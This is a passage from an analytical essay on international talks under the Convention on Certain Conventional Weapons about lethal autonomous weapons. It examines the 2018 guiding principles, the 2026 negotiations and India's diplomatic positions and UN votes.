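Moyes made a subtler objection to the first principle, that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Nobody in the talks had denied this, and he feared that repeating it would become a "comfortable mantra". Some evidence supports him. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate again said that humanitarian law fully applied, and added that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Gill had valued the principle as an early assurance to governments worried about the law, but opponents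 of a treaty could just as easily use it as a reason to go no further.

Still, the principles did not end the demand for new rules. In 2023 the parties instructed the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025 Brazil told the Group on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. A year later more than 70 states supported using the elements as a basis for negotiations.

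The 2026 elements had the same weakness as the principles. The Group recommended that states endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the phrase it had placed above Gill's list in 2018. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report understated the Group's progress, but considered it a good enough basis for negotiations. Both times, states agreed on a text by leaving its consequences for later, so the principles look more like an early case of this method than a replacement for a treaty.

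### The chair, the money and the veto

Gill was responsible for some of the slowness, because he chose a format in which expert panels took up four of the ten half-days in November 2017. But he had only fifteen days of formal meetings, partly because sessions were cancelled in 2017, while in den Bosch had thirty. Human Rights Watch had told delegates that the CCW succeeded on an issue only when it spent at least four weeks on it. Gill's fifteen days amounted to three weeks, and he had no mandate to negotiate.

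In den Bosch also worked differently, giving delegates a draft of the elements from his second session in 2024 and revising it repeatedly, with many informal consultations between meetings. More time and a concrete text probably helped the Group reach agreement in September 2026, but they did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The parties took up that question at their Seventh Review Conference in November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to the summary in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate.

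*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the parties weakened a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the draft on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions. By half past three, the parties had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

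Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for new law, and relied partly on delegates' accounts of a closed meeting. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, supports his main point that states did not commit to binding rules. Others judged the result more favourably. Switzerland's foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward", although a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it was better than nothing.

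The outcome makes it hard to blame Gill for the lack of a negotiating mandate in 2018. Russia had asked for "little steps" in 2017, and in September 2026 its delegate said its position had not changed. A later chair had twice the time, an agreed text and far more open support, but still could not get Russia to accept the word "negotiate", so a bolder chair in 2018 would probably have failed too. The events of 2026 are little help in judging whether Gill could have obtained stronger principles.

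Some evidence also supports Gill's belief that patience can change minds. Wareham had counted Belgium among the opponents of a treaty in 2018, and by 2026 it was proposing negotiations. But activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts since 2018, and that may have influenced governments more than the talks did. The growth in support is also hard to measure, because the Campaign's 28 states in 2018 wanted a ban, whereas the 70 in 2026 were willing to negotiate on a particular text.

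Nobody can know what would have happened if the talks had broken down openly in 2018. Supporters of a treaty might have taken the issue to the General Assembly, which decides by majority, and might by now have a treaty that doesn't include Russia or the United States. Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. If he is right, and if a treaty is worth having without the main military powers, the years of gradual work in Geneva caused a harmful delay. Gill had counted the membership of those powers as one of the CCW's advantages, but membership also gave Russia its veto.

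## What the chairmanship showed about India's approach

Delegations expect a chair to set national positions aside, so Gill's conduct is weak evidence of what India wanted. The patience he urged may have reflected Indian policy, his own judgement, or simply a chair's need to get every party to agree on a text. The parties appointed him by consensus in December 2016 and renewed his appointment the same way a year later, so Pakistan, India's main rival, could have blocked either decision. It blocked neither, so it presumably did not expect him to run the talks for India's benefit.

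Gill also did not fill his panels with Indian experts. Wareham counted one expert from India and three from Britain among the six on the November 2017 technology panel. None of the five experts at the April 2018 session came from an Indian university.

### India's statements from its own seat

Gill could not both chair the talks and speak for India. An earlier ambassador, D. B. Venkatesh Varma, had delivered India's statements at the three informal meetings. In November 2017 India was one of 49 countries that spoke in the general exchange of views, but it did not join the discussion of Gill's paper or the debate on the way ahead, in which 35 countries took part. The following week it spoke in the general debate at the parties' annual meeting but again stayed out of the exchange on Gill's report and the mandate for 2018. Pakistan spoke in all five discussions. The Indian delegation may have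 held back out of courtesy to its own ambassador, so its silence does not show that it agreed with him.

India's diplomats revealed more about its approach in their statements before and after Gill's term. In *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, Trisha Ray found that they had consistently warned against "premature, unnecessary" prohibitions and against stigmatising the technologies involved. Ray, who was a researcher at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, makes minor errors, such as placing the talks under the Conference on Disarmament, but she draws directly on India's statements.

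One of these, from 2014, sounds closer to the campaigners' position. India wanted international law to control armed conflict more tightly, without encouraging states to use lethal force merely because one side would lose fewer lives. By 2024 India's ambassador was putting more weight on the benefits of the new technologies and arguing that they could improve compliance with humanitarian law.

In March 2019, at the first session under Gill's successor, India described an autonomous weapon as one that would work independently once launched, adapt to its surroundings, tell friendly forces from opposing ones, learn, and make its own decisions instead of following pre-programmed responses. Ray thought this was close to the British definition, which describes a machine that understands a commander's broader intent and which, in her view, fits only science fiction. A government that defines the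 weapons this narrowly can easily accept strict rules on them, because the rules would cover almost nothing its armed forces might soon buy.

### How far the principles match Indian policy

Several of the ten principles resemble positions that India later set out in detail. In a May 2025 working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, India wrote that states must not restrict access to technology for peaceful and developmental purposes. It called terrorists' misuse of the weapons a grave concern. It also wanted human judgement and oversight, which could take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life cycle, much as Gill's sunrise slide had shown.

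But India also called the principles a strong foundation for further work, so in 2025 it may have been borrowing from the Group's text. The similar wording therefore cannot show that Gill wrote Indian policy into the principles in 2018.

The protection of peaceful uses is probably the closest match to India's approach. In June 2019, after he had left the chair, Gill told Ray in an interview that India was conscious of "the development opportunities" as well as the security aspects. He was describing his government's thinking, not his own work as chair. The Group had already agreed in 2017 that its work should not hamper civilian research, which any government with hopes for its technology industry had reason to want.

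The match on terrorism is even weaker evidence. The parties had put proliferation to armed groups on the Group's list of topics before Gill chaired a meeting, and at his first session it was Uganda and Pakistan that raised proliferation and the risk of an arms race. In its 2025 paper, India made a more distinctive demand, that states address the accountability of governments that aid and abet terrorists. India named no country, but it has long accused Pakistan of doing this. The principles contain no such demand. If India already wanted such a rule in 2018, Gill either left it out or knew that Pakistan would never accept it.

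Many governments also shared India's attachment to the CCW. In November 2023 Australia, China, Japan, Poland, Russia and the United States defended it as the place to discuss autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). Russia's delegate claimed the guiding principles had reaffirmed the Group as "the only and best forum", although Gill's Group had called the CCW only "an appropriate framework". That wording is also weaker than India's usual phrase, "the appropriate forum".

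### Explanations for India's caution

Some of the record suggests that India wanted to mediate between the supporters of a ban and the main military powers. It belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, which asked for a treaty in March 2018, but it was not on the Campaign's list of states that wanted new law. In August 2024 India's ambassador, Anupam Ray, told the Group that his government could support "a politically binding instrument based on the Guiding Principles" (*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2024). That is close to the compromise France and Germany had offered in 2017. Gill's mediation is weak evidence of India's intentions, because a chair who needs consensus has to mediate regardless of his government's views.

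Trisha Ray explained the caution differently. She called India's position "ambivalent by design" and thought the government wanted to stay free to develop technologies that might give it a strategic advantage. In June 2018, between Gill's last two sessions, a task force at the Indian defence ministry recommended uses of artificial intelligence in land, naval and air systems and in cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. India's defence research organisation was working on the Ghatak, a fast reconnaissance drone able to defend itself, and Indian state bodies were pursuing combat drones with Israel Aerospace Industries. Ray expected autonomous systems to appeal to a government that has to guard contested borders in extreme terrain, police the violence in Kashmir and the north-east, and watch for seaborne attacks like the one on Mumbai in 2008.

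This account has good evidence for India's interest in the technology but less for its fear of particular neighbours. Trisha Ray quoted the analyst Elsa Kania, who doubted that China's diplomatic support for limits would stop it from building the weapons. Indian diplomats have been less specific. Anupam Ray spoke of the parties' "differing security realities", and neither his statement nor the 2025 paper mentions China or Pakistan. The drones on Trisha Ray's list would not necessarily choose their own targets.

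India may also have been defending the CCW itself, where it has a veto. It is a party to all five protocols, as India (2023) told the Assembly's disarmament committee. Its record on landmines fits this explanation. India has not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW, but it accepts the CCW's amended protocol on mines. It argues that the protocol takes account of the defence needs of states with long borders. In 2023 it also abstained on the Assembly's resolutions on cluster munitions and the arms trade treaty.

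A government could easily have had all of these motives, but each would lead it to act differently. A government seeking to mediate would avoid voting in a small minority. One protecting the CCW would object most to talks held elsewhere, while one protecting its weapons programmes would care most about what the rules covered.

### Pakistan's different answer

Pakistan shares much of India's outlook on arms control, yet it was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Like India, it has stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In 2023 it gave nearly the same reasons as India, saying that it has long borders to guard and that the CCW balances humanitarian concerns against security.

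Both governments worried about unequal access to the technology. According to Ray, Pakistan wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons because it feared that countries without them would suffer most from them. India feared that rules would preserve the lead of countries that already had the technology, so it wanted to keep its own access open. Ray traced India's position to its older policy on nuclear weapons, under which it calls for global, "non-discriminatory" disarmament and distrusts arrangements that would limit only some states. The two countries may also have disagreed for the simpler reason that Pakistan would give up less under a ban if India is likely to build the weapons first.

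In November 2023 Pakistan's delegate told the United Nations disarmament committee that discussion of autonomous weapons should stay in the CCW and lead to a new protocol with prohibitions and regulations. He said other UN bodies could play a complementary role. Pakistan wanted a treaty within the CCW, so India's preference for that forum cannot explain its reluctance to support one.

### India's votes at the General Assembly

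The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. India cast a different vote in each of the first three years:

| Year | For–against–abstaining | India | Activity outside the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | Against | The Secretary-General to collect states' views and report |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | Abstained | Talks in New York open to all states |
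| 2025 | 156–5–8 | In favour | States encouraged to hold "further exchanges" |

India voted against the Austrian-led resolution in 2023, joined only by Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. China, Iran and Israel abstained, and Pakistan voted in favour. The United States called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum" and rejected any parallel process, but it still voted in favour, as did Australia, Japan and Poland. Supporting the CCW was evidently not enough to make a government vote no. India is also hard to describe as a bridge that year, since even the United States voted the other way.

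A year later India (2024) explained its abstention. It objected that parallel processes duplicated effort and resources, and for the same reason it abstained in separate votes on two paragraphs. It voted against another paragraph because it thought "contentious concepts" would widen the subject before states had agreed on definitions. It also voted against a reference to human rights law and international criminal law because it thought neither was the committee's business. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), which takes an Indian perspective, describes a similar worry among states that running several processes at once could fragment the debate.

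India moved from opposition in 2023 to abstention in 2024, even though the 2023 resolution had only asked for a report and the new one set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. If the forum had been India's only concern, its opposition should have hardened. It may have disliked being one of only five states against, or wanted to influence the next text. The full Assembly confirmed the resolution that December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

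In November 2025 India voted for the new General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Its explanation of vote acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum (India, 2025). The sponsors had made a concession, since the resolution did not order another round of the New York consultations, which 96 states had attended in May. This disappointed the campaigners. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls the text "a modest approach" that tries to complement the Group's work.

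India also made some concessions. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", and India supported the text as a whole. It abstained on the paragraph about human rights law this time instead of voting against it. That could reflect a softer position or just different wording, because in 2024 India had objected to the mention of criminal law in the same paragraph. Unlike Brazil and Sri Lanka, India did not sponsor the resolution.

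### The rules India was prepared to accept

India's 2025 working paper best indicates what India wanted from the talks. In it, India supported a prohibition on using fully autonomous lethal weapons "which cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). It wanted the Group to identify suitable regulations on the use of all other lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners also ask for prohibitions combined with regulations, so India had at least adopted the structure of their proposal.

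India's prohibition would add almost nothing to existing law, which already forbids the use of a weapon that cannot comply with it. Japan pointed out in 2023 that the Group had agreed on this point that year. The prohibition, like China's, would also leave states free to develop the weapons. Governments would apply the regulations according to "national policies and requirements", and safeguards such as automatic deactivation and training for commanders would be voluntary.

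India's understanding of autonomy had broadened since 2019, because it no longer required a machine that could learn. India now called a weapon fully autonomous if no human was involved while it identified, selected and engaged a target. But India narrowed the scope of any rules in other ways. They would cover only lethal weapons designed for use against people, and would exclude both uncrewed vehicles and any weapon already in use that a human operates or supervises.

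Under those exclusions, a ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles would fall outside the rules, because it does not target people and a crew supervises it. The anti-tank round that delegates discussed under Gill might also be exempt, since it was designed for use against vehicles, although there are people inside them. If "vehicles" includes aircraft, the Ghatak and India's planned combat drones would be exempt too. India argued that regulation should deal with a weapon's use and effects, not its technology, but that principle does not easily justify exempting whole classes of equipment. The exemption makes more sense as a way of protecting weapons that India has or hopes to have.

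The paper is also uneven on responsibility. India wrote that ultimate responsibility would always rest with the human operator or user, and that the Group should not prejudge discussions elsewhere about the responsibility of states. Yet India wanted the talks to address governments that help terrorists. Principle (b) of 2018 is broader and gives responsibility to humans in general.

India's enthusiasm for the guiding principles also somewhat supports the critics' fear that governments would be content with them. In 2024 Anupam Ray said the principles contained "a powerful norm", that autonomous weapons are not exempt from humanitarian law. Moyes had called the same point a comfortable mantra. Still, India was willing to turn the principles into a political commitment, which Russia did not offer to do.

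### The consensus decisions of 2026

India did not block the elements the Group adopted in September 2026 or the mandate the Review Conference agreed in November, though it could have blocked both, but this is little evidence of how enthusiastic it was about them. After the September session, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and "their allies" of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Her accusation is too vague to establish what India did, because India has no formal alliance with either country.

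The November decision fit easily with what India had already said. The parties had not committed to binding rules, and India had been ready since at least 2024 to support a politically binding instrument. India could therefore join the work without deciding whether it would ever accept a treaty. Even if Russia withdrew its objections, supporters of a treaty would still need the agreement of India, which wants many existing weapons left out.
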